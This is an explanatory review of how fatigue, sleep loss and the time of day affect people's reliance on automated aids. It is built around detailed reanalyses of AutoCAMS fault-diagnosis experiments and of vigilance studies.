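# Fatigue, sleep loss, shift length and reliance on automation

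## What fatigue is and how it could change reliance on automation

Fatigue is a reduced capacity or willingness to keep up performance. Sleep loss, the time of day, long periods of work and monotony can each cause it. An automated aid is a system that does part of a person's task, such as diagnosing a fault in a plant, marking a suspicious patch on a medical image, holding an aircraft on course or keeping a car in its lane. Usually a person remains responsible for the outcome and has to notice the aid's errors. Many of these people work at night, on long shifts, or for hours with very little to do, so they are often tired.

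The evidence does not consistently support the common guess that tired people rely more on automation and check it less. In the best-known experiment on the question, operators who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked an aid's advice more carefully than they did by day.

Some of the confusion comes from treating four things as one: feeling tired, monitoring a system less well, checking its advice less, and accepting wrong advice. A change in one does not show that the next has changed. For example, a pharmacist at the end of a night shift can feel exhausted and still look up every dose the computer proposes, while a colleague who also looks up every dose can misread one and accept a wrong dose.

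### Where fatigue comes from

Sleep loss takes two forms. Deprivation means going without sleep for at least one whole night, and restriction means sleeping too little for several nights in a row. In their review *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, Kayser, Puig and Estepp (2022) note that laboratories mostly study deprivation because one missed night quickly produces large effects, although restriction is what most people experience. Several short nights can impair thinking roughly as much as one or two nights without sleep, and recovery takes longer. The effects of restriction are also easy to miss. People who sleep four or six hours a night report growing sleepiness at first, but their ratings then nearly level off while their performance keeps falling.

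The circadian low is the period before and around dawn when the body clock brings alertness to its lowest, even in someone who has slept. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* (Borghetti, Curley and colleagues, 2024) summarises mathematical models of alertness, which combine this daily rhythm with a separate drive for sleep. The drive works like a reservoir that drains while a person is awake and refills during sleep. Many night-time experiments mix the two. A volunteer who gets up at 8 a.m. and starts a test 20 hours later starts it at 4 a.m., so a poor result could come from the long time awake, the hour, or both.

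Sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired performance that follow waking, is worst just after sleep and then fades. It typically clears in 15 to 30 minutes, according to the review *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*, though some studies found effects for up to two hours. According to *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*, it is worse when people wake from deep sleep, after earlier sleep loss, or between about three and five in the morning if they normally sleep from eleven to seven. It matters for anyone who may have to make a decision right after a nap, such as an on-call doctor.

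Two further kinds of fatigue come from the work itself. One builds with time on task, which is how long someone has been at the same task without a break. Its classic symptom is the vigilance decrement, a decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on. The other, passive fatigue, is the tiredness and disengagement that come from monitoring something that demands little action. Automation readily produces it, and even a driver who slept well can develop it after an hour of watching a car steer itself. The book chapter *Fatigue, automation and autonomy*, which reviews research on driving and on unmanned vehicles, describes how automation can tire its operator, who may then use the automation badly.

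### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to measure sleepiness is to ask people to rate it. On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, people rate how sleepy they were over the previous ten minutes, from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("very sleepy, great effort to keep alert, fighting sleep"), as worded in *Auditive beta stimulation as a countermeasure against driver fatigue*. A score of 7 means sleepy but not yet struggling to stay awake. Researchers often use it as a warning threshold, and *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, a study with an interest in aviation, treats scores of 7 or more as operationally unsafe. The ratings are only loosely related to performance. *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research* cites a correlation of 0.56 between the scale and a set of reaction-time and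 brain-wave measures, from a study of only 16 women. Self-ratings are also less reliable when people have had short nights, because they stop noticing how impaired they are.

The psychomotor vigilance task measures performance directly. A person watches a screen for ten minutes and presses a button as fast as possible to stop a running millisecond counter, which appears at random intervals of two to ten seconds. Researchers count a response slower than 500 milliseconds as a lapse. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* separates lapses longer than three seconds from the rest, because the eyes are probably closed in 95% of them, whereas people make nearly all their prompt responses with their eyes open. A three-minute version of the task exists for use in workplaces.

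Cameras can track the eyes instead. The usual index, PERCLOS, is the percentage of time the eyes are at least 80% closed. Wierwille and colleagues established it in a driving simulator. *Fatigue Driving Detection Method Based on Combination of BP Neural Network* explains that it picks up slow eyelid droops rather than blinks. Abe (2023), in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, found it among the best-validated passive measures of drowsiness. It rises after sleep loss and at night, in simulators and on real roads. But Abe also lists cases where it did not respond: moderate drowsiness, older adults, and aviation tasks.

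None of these measures is specific to fatigue. Kayser and colleagues note that people blink more often both when they are tired and when their mental load drops, and that boredom and mind-wandering can also cause lapses of attention. Automation lowers mental load and causes boredom, so more blinking or more lapses during automated driving don't necessarily mean that the driver is sleepy.

The vigilance task also does not measure whether an operator decides to check an aid, and this gap matters more for reliance on automation. The task measures how a person reacts when a signal appears, but an operator usually has to decide to open a gauge or pull up a record without a prompt on the screen.

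### Reliance and the errors that can follow from it

People install automation in order to rely on it, so reliance is not itself an error. It becomes a problem when people rely on a system more than its performance warrants. Researchers have a few terms for this.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acting on an aid's output, or leaving a task to it, in place of one's own checking or control | A driver lets the car do the steering |
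| Verification | Looking up independent information to test an aid's advice before acting on it | An operator reads the tank gauge before ordering the repair that the aid proposes |
| Automation bias | Using an automated cue as a substitute for seeking and weighing information oneself | A doctor reads the computer's label on a heart trace and skips the trace |
| Complacency | Monitoring an automated system less than its failure risk warrants | A pilot stops scanning the instruments because the autopilot has never failed |
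| Commission error | Following automated advice that is wrong | An operator replaces a sound valve after the aid misdiagnoses a leak |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the automation did not flag it | A radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked |

Automation bias and complacency overlap, and researchers do not always use the terms consistently. Complacency means monitoring too little. Automation bias means relying on the machine's cue instead of searching and judging for oneself, which the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described in 1996 as a kind of mental shortcut. A person can make a commission error either by never looking at the contrary evidence or by looking at it and giving it too little weight because the computer had already supplied an answer. An investigator who sees only the wrong repair order cannot tell which happened.

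"Less than its failure risk warrants" is also hard to apply, because a researcher needs some standard for how much checking was worth doing before calling an operator complacent. Someone who verifies seven recommendations in ten is complacent if the aid is unreliable, but perhaps more careful than necessary if it is excellent.

### Four predictions

The theory that comes up most often in this field is compensatory control, by the British psychologist Robert Hockey. It starts from the observation that tired people often perform their main task surprisingly well. In Borghetti and colleagues' account, a person continually compares their performance with a goal. While the gap is small, well-learned skills close it with little felt effort. When the gap grows too large, something like an internal monitor detects it. The person can then keep the goal and put in more effort, which causes strain and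 discomfort, or lower the goal, which avoids the discomfort but lets performance drop.

*Separating the effects of task load and task motivation*, by Earle, Hockey and colleagues, also describes this in terms of a limit that people set on how much effort they will give a task. When demands reach the limit, people may raise it if the goal still matters to them, or they may leave it where it is or even lower it. Extra effort on the main task tends to leave less for everything else. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* describes the hidden side effects in Hockey's model: attention narrows, peripheral tasks suffer, and people turn to rules of thumb that take less thought.

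This theory leads to two opposite predictions about automation. If tired people lower their goals to save effort, they should check less, because they already have the aid's answer and verifying it takes effort. If they compensate, they should check more, because they know they are impaired and want to protect the result. Which happens depends largely on whether they see checking as part of the main task. A plant operator who sees the job as repairing the right fault has reason to keep checking and neglect the paperwork instead, while one who sees it as keeping the plant running, and relies on the aid for diagnosis, can drop the checking as an extra.

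Because the theory fits both results, it risks explaining nothing unless the two responses can be told apart. Someone who compensates should report high effort and do worse on secondary tasks while maintaining performance on the main task. Someone who has lowered the goal should do worse on the main task without that strain. A study that records only how often people checked therefore cannot test the theory.

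Researchers also disagree about what effort is. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* presents effort in Hockey's model as a limited resource that long or intense stress can drain. But Earle and colleagues set out Hockey's later view, that fatigue is a signal steering people away from unrewarding activity rather than a depletion of energy. People can override this signal when the goal is important enough. Hockey calls fatigue an emotion in *The Psychology of Fatigue* (2013). There is a similar dispute about ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use, and decision fatigue, the idea that many decisions push later ones towards the easy option. If effort runs out, careful checking must eventually fail however much the operator cares, but if fatigue is about motivation, a good reason to check may restore the checking.

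Trying harder may still lead people to put in less effort later. Earle and colleagues found that students they had urged to try harder during a demanding simulation used more low-effort strategies on a fault-finding task afterwards. With 28 participants, this is suggestive at best, but an operator who checks carefully through the first half of a night might check less thoroughly in the second.

Another possibility is that tired people intend to check but lapse. Borghetti and colleagues build on a computer model in which fatigue produces "microlapses", gaps in control that last tens of milliseconds and accumulate as a task goes on. The model reproduced results from a simple reaction task in which the share of responses slower than half a second rose from 1% early on to over 5% by the end. If the same thing happens on the larger scale of supervising a machine, an operator would sometimes fail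 to open a gauge they meant to open, or look at a reading without registering it. Such lapses should make checking irregular, whereas saving effort should reduce it throughout. The two explanations overlap, however, because Borghetti and colleagues link microlapses to a shifting balance between the motive to perform and the motive to be comfortable.

The remaining prediction is that fatigue could make people trust automation too much or too little. *Fatigue, automation and autonomy* lists calibrating trust, which means matching it to the system's actual reliability, among the challenges for operators of automated systems. A tired person may doubt their own judgement and defer to the machine, or may become wary after one false alarm and ignore it. This is the least specific of the predictions because it allows for either effect, and testing it requires asking people how much they trust the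 aid as well as observing what they do.

### How more checking can go with more errors

A little arithmetic helps to keep checking and error apart. Suppose that an aid gives wrong advice. Let *c* be the chance that the person checks it, and *d* the chance that a check, once made, exposes the error. If people reject advice only when a check exposes a problem, the chance of rejection is *c* × *d*, and

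chance of accepting wrong advice = 1 − *c* × *d*.

The numbers below are invented, purely to show how the formula behaves.

| Invented case | *c* | *d* | Wrong advice accepted | Accepted without a check | Checked, but error missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.80 | 0.90 | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| Tired but careful | 0.95 | 0.70 | 33.5% | 5% | 28.5% |
| Tired and careless | 0.60 | 0.90 | 46% | 40% | 6% |

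The tired but careful operator checks more than the rested one but still accepts more wrong advice, because each check is less likely to catch an error. Checking more often would not close the gap, because with *d* at 0.70, even someone who checked every recommendation would accept 30% of the wrong ones. A reminder to check might help the careless tired operator a lot but do almost nothing for the careful one, who needs clearer evidence on the screen, a second person to check, or sleep.

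*d* may fall with fatigue. Kayser and colleagues report that people get worse at detecting and correcting errors the longer they stay awake, and that sleep deprivation harms flexible thinking more than logical, rule-based tasks. If that carries over, a night of poor sleep should impair comparing two numbers less than working out why a diagnosis does not fit.

The formula leaves out people who may reject advice on a hunch without checking, or who may check, find the contradiction and follow the aid anyway. In practice, *c* and *d* are also not independent, since a tired operator may open more gauges and spend less time on each. The same reasoning covers omission errors if *c* becomes the chance of looking at the system while the problem is present and *d* becomes the chance of noticing it.

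### Why accepting more advice is weak evidence

Many studies of people at work, and some experiments, record only how often people go along with an aid. That rate is a poor measure of over-reliance when the aid is usually right. If an aid is correct 95 times in 100 and everyone accepts all of its correct advice, then on the invented figures above the rested operator accepts 96.4 recommendations in 100 and the tired, careless one accepts 97.3. The two rates differ by less than one percentage point, even though the careless operator accepts wrong advice far more often.

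Acceptance can also rise for a good reason. If an expert overrules ten correct recommendations in every 100 when rested but accepts them when tired, the acceptance rate rises by ten percentage points and the decisions improve. Relying more on an aid that is right 95% of the time is also a sensible response to fatigue if the expert's unaided accuracy falls from 90% when rested to 80% when exhausted.

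A study can show over-reliance only if it includes wrong advice and records how people responded to it. An aid that is right 95% of the time gives wrong advice in only about five of every hundred decisions. Experimenters can collect more cases by making the aid fail more often, but that gives participants a good reason to check it more.

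## A night-time experiment with a fault-diagnosis aid after 20 hours awake

The experiment in which sleep-deprived operators checked their aid more carefully grew out of research for spaceflight. In the 1990s, Robert Hockey and other psychologists at the University of Hull built a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system to study how people run a complicated, largely automatic plant in bad conditions. In 1998, Hockey, Wastell and Sauer published a sleep-loss experiment that used the simulation. *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments* (Sauer, 1997), a doctoral thesis supervised by Hockey, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

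Sixteen volunteers, mostly postgraduates in science and engineering, trained for about six hours. Each then ran the system in four two-hour sessions, two after a normal night and two after a supervised night without sleep. Their main task was to keep the cabin's oxygen, carbon dioxide and pressure within limits, which required them to intervene when a component failed. They also had to acknowledge alarms, record tank levels every four minutes and keep a written log of faults.

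After a night awake, the volunteers did the main task about as well as when rested. The cabin values were out of range 13.2% of the time, against 12.5% when rested, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rated their effort about ten points higher on a 100-point scale and looked at the cabin readings less often. They also intervened slightly more, and all the increase came from switching things on and off, which takes less forethought than choosing a new setting. Sauer suggests that they had moved to a riskier strategy of waiting for an alarm instead of checking for problems. Waiting for an alarm is a kind of reliance on automation, even though nobody had given them any advice to follow.

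How well tired operators protect the main task depends partly on which task is considered the main one. Sauer treated the fault log as secondary. With free access to all the readings, rested volunteers correctly logged 72% of the faults and sleep-deprived volunteers 59%. With an interface that hid most readings until an alarm came on, sleep loss made little difference to fault logging, but sleep-deprived volunteers took about twice as long to acknowledge alarms as in any other condition. A few volunteers admitted afterwards that they had deliberately left alarms unanswered because an active alarm gave them full access to the controls.

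Sauer, Wastell, Hockey and Earle followed this in 2003 with a laboratory simulation of occasional night work. Performance did not change on the main task but fell on a secondary task, according to a short summary in *Auditory Attention and Comprehension During a Simulated Night Shift* (Pilcher, Jennings and colleagues, 2016). After these two studies, it was reasonable to expect that a tired operator with an automated adviser would save effort by letting it diagnose faults.

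### The plant, the alarm and the aid

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, tested this in Berlin with AutoCAMS, a later version of the simulation. Its five subsystems keep the air in a space capsule breathable and run by themselves until something breaks, such as a valve that leaks. A master alarm then comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to identify the fault and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator has to control the affected subsystem by hand. If the repair was correct, the warning light turns green. If not, it stays red and the operator has to keep controlling the subsystem until a correct repair is complete.

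The gauges and history graphs are hidden until the operator clicks on one, which then stays visible for ten seconds. This lets the researchers record which information each person looked at before acting. Operators also have two side tasks. They enter the carbon dioxide level every minute, and they click on a "communication link" icon as fast as possible whenever it appears, about twice a minute.

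The aid is called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent). Half of the participants had a version that only named the fault and left the repair and manual control to them. The other half had a version that also did the repair and manual control once the participant confirmed the diagnosis.

The participants were 32 engineering students aged 19 to 32, who each received €150. The researchers excluded extreme evening types. After a four-hour training session and a test, each student completed a day session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and a night session from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., a week apart. Half started with the day session. Before both sessions they got up at 8 a.m., which the researchers checked with an activity monitor, so they had been awake for 20 hours when the night session began.

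Each session had five blocks of 40 minutes, with six faults in each. The students worked without the aid in the first and last blocks and with it in the middle three. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until the end of the fourth block of the second session, when it misdiagnosed an extra fault. By then each student had seen it diagnose 36 faults correctly. Students who had started with the day session met the wrong diagnosis in the night session, at around seven in the morning, almost 23 hours after getting up. The others met it in the day session. The researchers had told everyone that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and had warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

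### More checking at night

| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (nearly asleep) | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Average reaction time on the psychomotor vigilance task | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Time from the alarm to the first repair order | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Share of the needed readings opened before that order | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

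The students felt much sleepier at night, and sleepier still as the session went on. Even so, they took longer before ordering a repair and opened more of the readings they needed to confirm the diagnosis. Both differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, and neither depended on which version of the aid the student had.

However, the time measure is weak evidence of care because it covers everything between the alarm and the repair order. A sleepy person who reads slowly and hunts for the right menu item will seem careful by this measure without checking anything extra. The count of readings avoids this problem because slowness alone would not make anyone open more of the readings on Reichenbach and colleagues' list of those needed for each fault.

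The daytime figure of 92% left little room for improvement, so the rise to 97% is not trivial. An operator needs two to four readings for most faults in AutoCAMS. At three readings per fault, the 18 faults that the aid diagnosed correctly in each session required about 54 readings, of which the average student skipped about four by day and one or two at night.

The students took the vigilance test just before the night session, and even the slowest tenth of their responses averaged 446 milliseconds, below the 500 milliseconds that counts as a lapse. They were clearly sleepy at that point, but not nodding off. Someone on a fourth consecutive night shift might be in a much worse state.

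### One wrong diagnosis

People who cite this experiment usually cite the last row of the table, which rests on eight commission errors. Reichenbach and colleagues tested this result with an analysis of variance, which gave a *p*-value below 0.02, but that method suits measured quantities better than a yes-or-no outcome in small groups. Fisher's exact test works directly from the counts. If day or night made no difference, the eight students who followed the wrong diagnosis would have fallen into the two groups by chance. There are 10,518,300 ways to pick eight students out of 32, and in 195,910 of these the night group contains at most one of the eight, which gives a probability of 0.019. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles it to *p* = 0.037.

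Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 27 experiments. *p* would have been 0.11 if one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, or 0.08 if one fewer had done so by day.

The size of the effect is even less certain. The error rates were 43.75% by day and 6.25% at night, a difference of 37.5 percentage points. Newcombe's method, which works well for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 61 points, so sleep loss may have prevented most commission errors or only a few of them. The data are fairly strong evidence that it did not cause a large increase.

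Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran a similar experiment with other students and no sleep loss. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis, almost the same as the daytime rate in the sleep study. The fault was not hard to identify, since 13 of 14 students who worked without an aid got it right. If sleep-deprived students also followed wrong diagnoses 43% of the time, a group of 16 would contain one error or none in only about two of every thousand experiments.

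But the rate among rested people is not always 43%. Manzey and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments from their group, in which 21% and 75% of participants made a commission error. If the true rate were 21%, one error or none among 16 people would occur about 12% of the time, so that result would not be surprising. The safest comparison is therefore still the one within the sleep study, although its interval is wide.

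### Did the extra checking prevent the errors?

Reichenbach and colleagues think so, and their daytime data are consistent with this. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had opened an average of 61.5% of the readings needed to test it, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. The seven had also checked less and less as the session went on, but the nine stayed careful.

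In the 2012 experiment, however, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but ordered the wrong repair anyway. Once the readings stopped matching the diagnosis, the students who caught the error spent longer on each one than these 11 did. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues traced commission errors to three sources: incomplete checking, deliberately discounting contrary information, and looking at it without taking it in.

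In the previous section's formula, opening more readings raises *c*, the chance of a check, but not *d*, the chance that a check exposes the error. Fifteen of the 16 students rejected the wrong diagnosis at night, so both must have been high. The experiment showed no sign of the invented "tired but careful" operator, who checks more but is less likely to spot the error. One reason may be that checking a diagnosis in AutoCAMS mostly means comparing a few readings with a pattern learned in training. Kayser and colleagues noted that this kind of rule-based work holds up better without sleep than flexible thinking does. The result might have been different with an aid whose mistakes took more investigation to uncover.

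The students' slowness at night could even have helped them. Judging by the averages in the table, they took about a tenth longer for each needed reading they opened. Reichenbach and colleagues did not report how long people looked at each reading for the critical fault, so it is hard to know whether the night group were studying the numbers or just moving slowly.

The published averages also suggest that experience with the aid mattered. The 16 students who were given the wrong diagnosis during the day were in their second session. They opened roughly 87% of the needed readings that day, calculated from the separate figures for those who made the error and those who did not. The daytime average across all 32 students was 92%, so the other 16, who were new to the aid, must have opened about 97%, the same as the night-time average.

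If that is right, nearly all the daytime slackness came from rested people in their second session with an aid that had never yet been wrong. Students whose second session was at night showed much less of it, if any. Sleep loss may then have stopped complacency from developing, rather than making people more careful than they were at the start. This is a reconstruction from rounded averages, and Reichenbach and colleagues did not report an analysis by order of sessions. Students whose second session was by day may also have trusted the aid more than those who first used it by day, because they had first used it in the small hours, when they most needed help.

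### What the night cost

Along with the extra checking, students reported more effort and a higher overall workload at night. By day, they responded to the communication icon faster with the aid (1.91 seconds) than without it (2.01 seconds). At night, their responses slowed as the session went on, even in the blocks with the aid. Their carbon dioxide entries, the other secondary task, did not get worse.

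On the main task, the students identified faults as accurately at night as by day. They were right more than 98% of the time with the aid and more than 90% of the time in the manual blocks. But oxygen spent longer outside its safe range at night, so they did not fully protect the main task either. The version of the aid that carried out repairs helped more with this task. Students who had it identified faults as fast at night as by day while it was available, whereas those with the diagnosis-only version were slower at first and then caught up.

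When the researchers removed the aid for the last block, however, students who had used the repairing version took considerably longer to identify faults at night than by day. Those who had used the diagnosis-only version showed no such slowdown. The evidence is borderline (*p* = 0.05 for identification time and just under 0.09 for oxygen control), so the finding needs replication before anyone bases policy on it. The result is consistent with the 2012 experiment, in which rested students who lost the repairing aid became slightly worse at keeping oxygen in range, while the other aided students improved with practice.

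Lack of practice explains this only in part, because both versions of the aid had diagnosed the faults and neither group had needed to find one unaided for two hours. Only the repairing version had also taken over the manual control. Perhaps carrying out the repairs kept the diagnosis-only group more involved with the plant, which would matter most to people who were struggling to stay alert. Catching an aid's mistake and running the plant without the aid are different abilities. A tired operator might therefore cope badly if the aid shut down altogether, even if the commission errors alone suggest that the operator is a good safeguard against a faulty aid.

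### Why tired students might have checked more

Reichenbach and colleagues mainly explain the results with Hockey's theory of compensatory control. The higher effort ratings and slower responses to the icon both fit the theory. But less checking would have fitted it too, and they acknowledge that clear predictions were difficult to derive from it. The measurements of effort and side jobs make compensation plausible, but they don't show why it would take the form of more checking.

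The instructions probably explain much of this result. The researchers had explicitly told the students to verify each diagnosis, so checking was part of the main task. In Sauer's experiment, by contrast, volunteers chose how often to look at the cabin between alarms, and tired volunteers looked less. The two results would both make sense if people under strain keep doing what they have been told matters and cut back on what they have to remember to do by themselves.

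Caution is another possible explanation. Reichenbach and colleagues cite two studies, by Killgore (2007) and by Chaumet and colleagues (2009), in which up to 36 hours without sleep made people less willing to take risks. In *Mechanisms of cognitive control in cadet pilots*, cadets who took a hard visual memory test at ten in the evening were slower and more accurate than cadets who took it at seven in the morning. The researchers thought the evening group had deliberately slowed down because they felt tired and knew the test was hard. However, nobody measured the Berlin students' attitude to risk, and it is hard to distinguish a person who becomes cautious because they know they are impaired from one who is compensating.

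Reichenbach and colleagues also suggest that the students may have opened gauges to keep busy and stay awake. They add that the effect might then appear only in jobs with a fairly low workload, where people need a way to fight sleepiness and have time for it. The study could have tested this idea, since someone clicking to stay awake should open irrelevant readings as well as needed ones, but the paper reports only the needed ones. The slower responses to the icon count somewhat against the idea, since a person looking for things to do would presumably welcome the icon, but sleepiness slows simple reactions anyway.

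### How far the result reaches

The master alarm signalled every fault, including the one the aid misdiagnosed, so students never had to notice a fault unprompted, the step at which performance declined in Sauer's experiment. This rules out the usual kind of omission error. Reichenbach and colleagues counted only the readings that students opened between the alarm and the first repair order. Their results therefore concern how tired people use advice once they have been alerted, and cannot show whether the same people would have kept watch over a plant that gave no alarm.

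Checking also took little effort. A click revealed a reading at once, and most faults needed only a few readings. In the 2012 experiment, the students opened 97.6% of the readings they needed when two were enough, but completed only 91.1% of the steps when a proper check also meant intervening in the system. Users of the repairing aid in particular tended to skip those interventions. Testing a recommendation takes much more effort for a night nurse who has to log in to a second system or phone a colleague, and the night-time experiment provides no evidence on whether sleep loss makes people less willing to make that effort.

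The aid failed only once for each student, after 36 correct diagnoses. A first failure is worth studying because people tend to become complacent when automation has worked well for a long time (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*). But 36 diagnoses in two sessions is a short record compared with the years a control-room operator may spend with the same system. One failure per person also can't show whether careful checking would last through a second bad night, or what tired people do after an aid has already failed them once.

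The volunteers were young, trained and paid, and were doing something unusual. Students who stay up all night for a study of sleep loss can guess that the researchers are looking for mistakes, and may take pride in not making any. The task was probably also quite absorbing. When Pilcher and colleagues kept 62 students awake for 28 hours and played them audiobooks, comprehension suffered more at night for dull, difficult passages than for interesting, easy ones. An operator working a routine night shift at a plant they have known for ten years has less reason to treat each diagnosis as a test.

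The night session combined long wakefulness with the circadian low, so either could have changed the students' behaviour. The two also amplify each other, so their effects can't be separated statistically afterwards. Santhi, Horowitz and colleagues note that the body clock's effect on thinking grows with the pressure to sleep. *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, summarises a meta-analysis that found sleep deprivation about three times as harmful during the body's night as during its day. Sauer's sleep-deprived volunteers, who looked at their readings less, worked from nine in the morning until noon, after the low had passed. The Berlin students may therefore have been careful mainly because of the hour rather than lost sleep. Separating the two effects requires testing people who have slept but have to work before dawn, as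 Clegg and colleagues later did with the same simulation.

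## The same kind of aid at five in the morning, and the effect on vigilance

In 2015, Clegg and colleagues used AutoCAMS to test people at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., none of whom had been up all night. If the hour alone makes people more careful, the 5 a.m. group should check more than the 5 p.m. group, even after going to bed as usual.

The volunteers trained at midday on two tasks. Two or three days later they came back to do one in the early morning and the other in the late afternoon. One task was AutoCAMS, with 49 people, and the other was a battery of four simultaneous jobs, with 47. Nobody did the same task at both hours, so every comparison is between different people.

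In AutoCAMS, the aid gave a diagnosis of each fault and instructions for dealing with it, such as turning the oxygen flow to high. Both were correct throughout the first two blocks. Ten minutes into the third, a fault occurred and both were wrong. In the last block, the aid was unavailable. As in Berlin, a master alarm signalled every fault, and the researchers had told the volunteers to verify the aid's diagnoses.

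### More checking without better repairs

Before the aid's first failure, the 5 a.m. group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 5 p.m. group. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person from the 5 a.m. group would look more often than a randomly chosen person from the 5 p.m. group about 68% of the time. After the aid had failed, the groups no longer differed reliably.

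These looks came before the alarm, so they measure how closely people watched the plant rather than how they treated advice. The result is the opposite of that in Sauer's experiment, where volunteers who had missed a night's sleep looked at the cabin readings less.

The early group also seemed to check the advice more carefully. They took more diagnostic steps when the aid was wrong than when it was right, while the late group took the same number on average in both cases. But a reliable change in only one group does not show that the groups differ, and the direct test of that difference gave *p* = 0.08.

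The extra effort brought no measurable benefit. On the fault that the aid misdiagnosed, an average of only 17% of the repairs people ordered were correct, with no reliable difference between morning and afternoon. Anyone who tried a wrong repair before the right one scored at most 50%, and the 17% average means that at most about one person in six ordered only the right repair. The affected gas was also out of range for about as long in the morning as in the afternoon.

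Clegg and colleagues did not report how many of the wrong repairs were ones the aid had proposed, so this is not a rate of commission errors. But accuracy was 89% when the aid was right and 66% when people had no aid, which suggests that the wrong advice misled many of them. The comparison with the unaided block is rough, because that block came last, after people had seen the aid fail.

The formula 1 − *c* × *d* shows how more checking can make so little difference. Suppose that 60% of people check the advice (*c*) and that a check exposes the error 28% of the time (*d*). About 17% then reject the advice. If the share who check rises to 80%, the share who reject it rises to 22%, and even if everyone checked, 72% would accept the wrong advice. These values are invented to match the overall result. The published standard error implies an uncertainty of roughly ten percentage points in the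 difference between the groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of five points. The 5 a.m. group may also have checked more but understood less of what they saw, so that the two effects cancelled out.

Training probably explains much of the difference from the Berlin students, who had four hours of training and nearly all rejected the wrong diagnosis at night. Clegg and colleagues' volunteers had a 30-to-40-minute slide presentation and five minutes of practice. Opening more gauges does little to help someone who doesn't know how a leaking valve shows up on them.

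The experiment only partly separates the effect of the hour from the effect of lost sleep. Clegg and colleagues did not report how sleepy participants were or how much they had slept the night before, and people who have to be in a laboratory at 5 a.m. have probably slept less than usual. Volunteers whose first session was at 5 a.m. returned for their second at 5 p.m. the same day, so some of those who used the aid in the afternoon had been up since before dawn.

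### The red light that people missed

The battery of four jobs gave a different result. The volunteers had to keep a moving target centred, answer radio calls addressed to them, route fuel around failed pumps, and watch a small panel of lights and dials. They could act on only one job at a time. If a red light came on in the panel, they had ten seconds to click on it.

People caught 85% of the red lights at 5 p.m. and 64% at 5 a.m. This drop occurred only when the target was hard to track. Performance on the other three jobs was not reliably worse at 5 a.m., and fuel management was, if anything, slightly better.

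The red light was one of three kinds of signal on the panel, and hard tracking was one of three conditions, so there were nine chances to find a difference. The reported test corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.015. Across nine independent tests, at least one *p*-value that small would turn up by chance about one time in eight. The result is more believable than that suggests because Clegg and colleagues had predicted it. A meta-analysis by some of the same team had found that sleep loss harms vigilance and simple reactions considerably more than complex tasks.

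At 5 a.m., people looked at gauges more often in AutoCAMS but missed more lights in the battery. Clegg and colleagues suggest that passive watching is hard to sustain, so people make it active by inspecting the system. AutoCAMS left them time for that between faults. In the battery, a difficult tracking task took up their attention, and people in an earlier study had rated the panel of lights as boring and usually as the least important of the four tasks. This fits Hockey's theory of compensatory control. The volunteers at 5 a.m. may have been making the same effort with both systems, but in the battery they directed it to tasks other than the panel.

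### How sleep loss steepens the decline

A tired person's attention lapses briefly and then recovers, rather than fading evenly, and the lapses become more frequent the longer the task goes on. Sleep loss therefore worsens the ordinary vigilance decrement.

Maire, Reichert and colleagues (2014), in *Time-on-task decrement in vigilance is modulated by inter-individual vulnerability*, kept 29 healthy adults awake for 40 hours and gave them a ten-minute vigilance test every four hours. At four in the morning, after 21 hours awake, people had reliably more lapses in the last three minutes of the test than in the first three. When the same people took regular naps over 40 hours instead, lapses increased much less within a test. Sleepy people could still react quickly, but less consistently. People's fastest responses also slowed towards the end of a test, but time awake did not affect how much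 they slowed.

Maire and colleagues describe this as an unstable state, in which the processes that start sleep intrude on wakefulness. People can compensate for a few minutes, but then begin to fail. Carriers of one variant of a body-clock gene had more lapses than carriers of another by the end of the test, but not at the start. Neither motivation nor perceived effort accounted for the difference. These lapses, at least, seem more likely to be involuntary than the result of a decision to save effort.

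Short tests can miss much of the effect of sleep loss. Caldwell, Ramspott and Gardner (1998), in *The Impact of Task Length on Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB) Performance*, gave half-hour sessions on the same type of battery that Clegg and colleagues used to 17 pilots and flight students who stayed awake for 38 hours. Averaged over rested and sleep-deprived sessions, missed lights rose from 0.11 in the first ten minutes to 0.46 in the last ten, and missed dial readings doubled from 0.71 to 1.42. Sleep loss affected missed lights only in the last ten minutes, and the evidence for that was borderline. Clegg and colleagues' trials lasted only ten minutes each, so performance on a real watch at 5 a.m. might be considerably worse than in their trials.

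The pilots did worst at about nine in the morning, 25 hours after waking, rather than in the session just after five. This may help explain Sauer's result, since his volunteers also worked later in the morning and may have been too tired by then to keep up the extra monitoring seen at 5 a.m.

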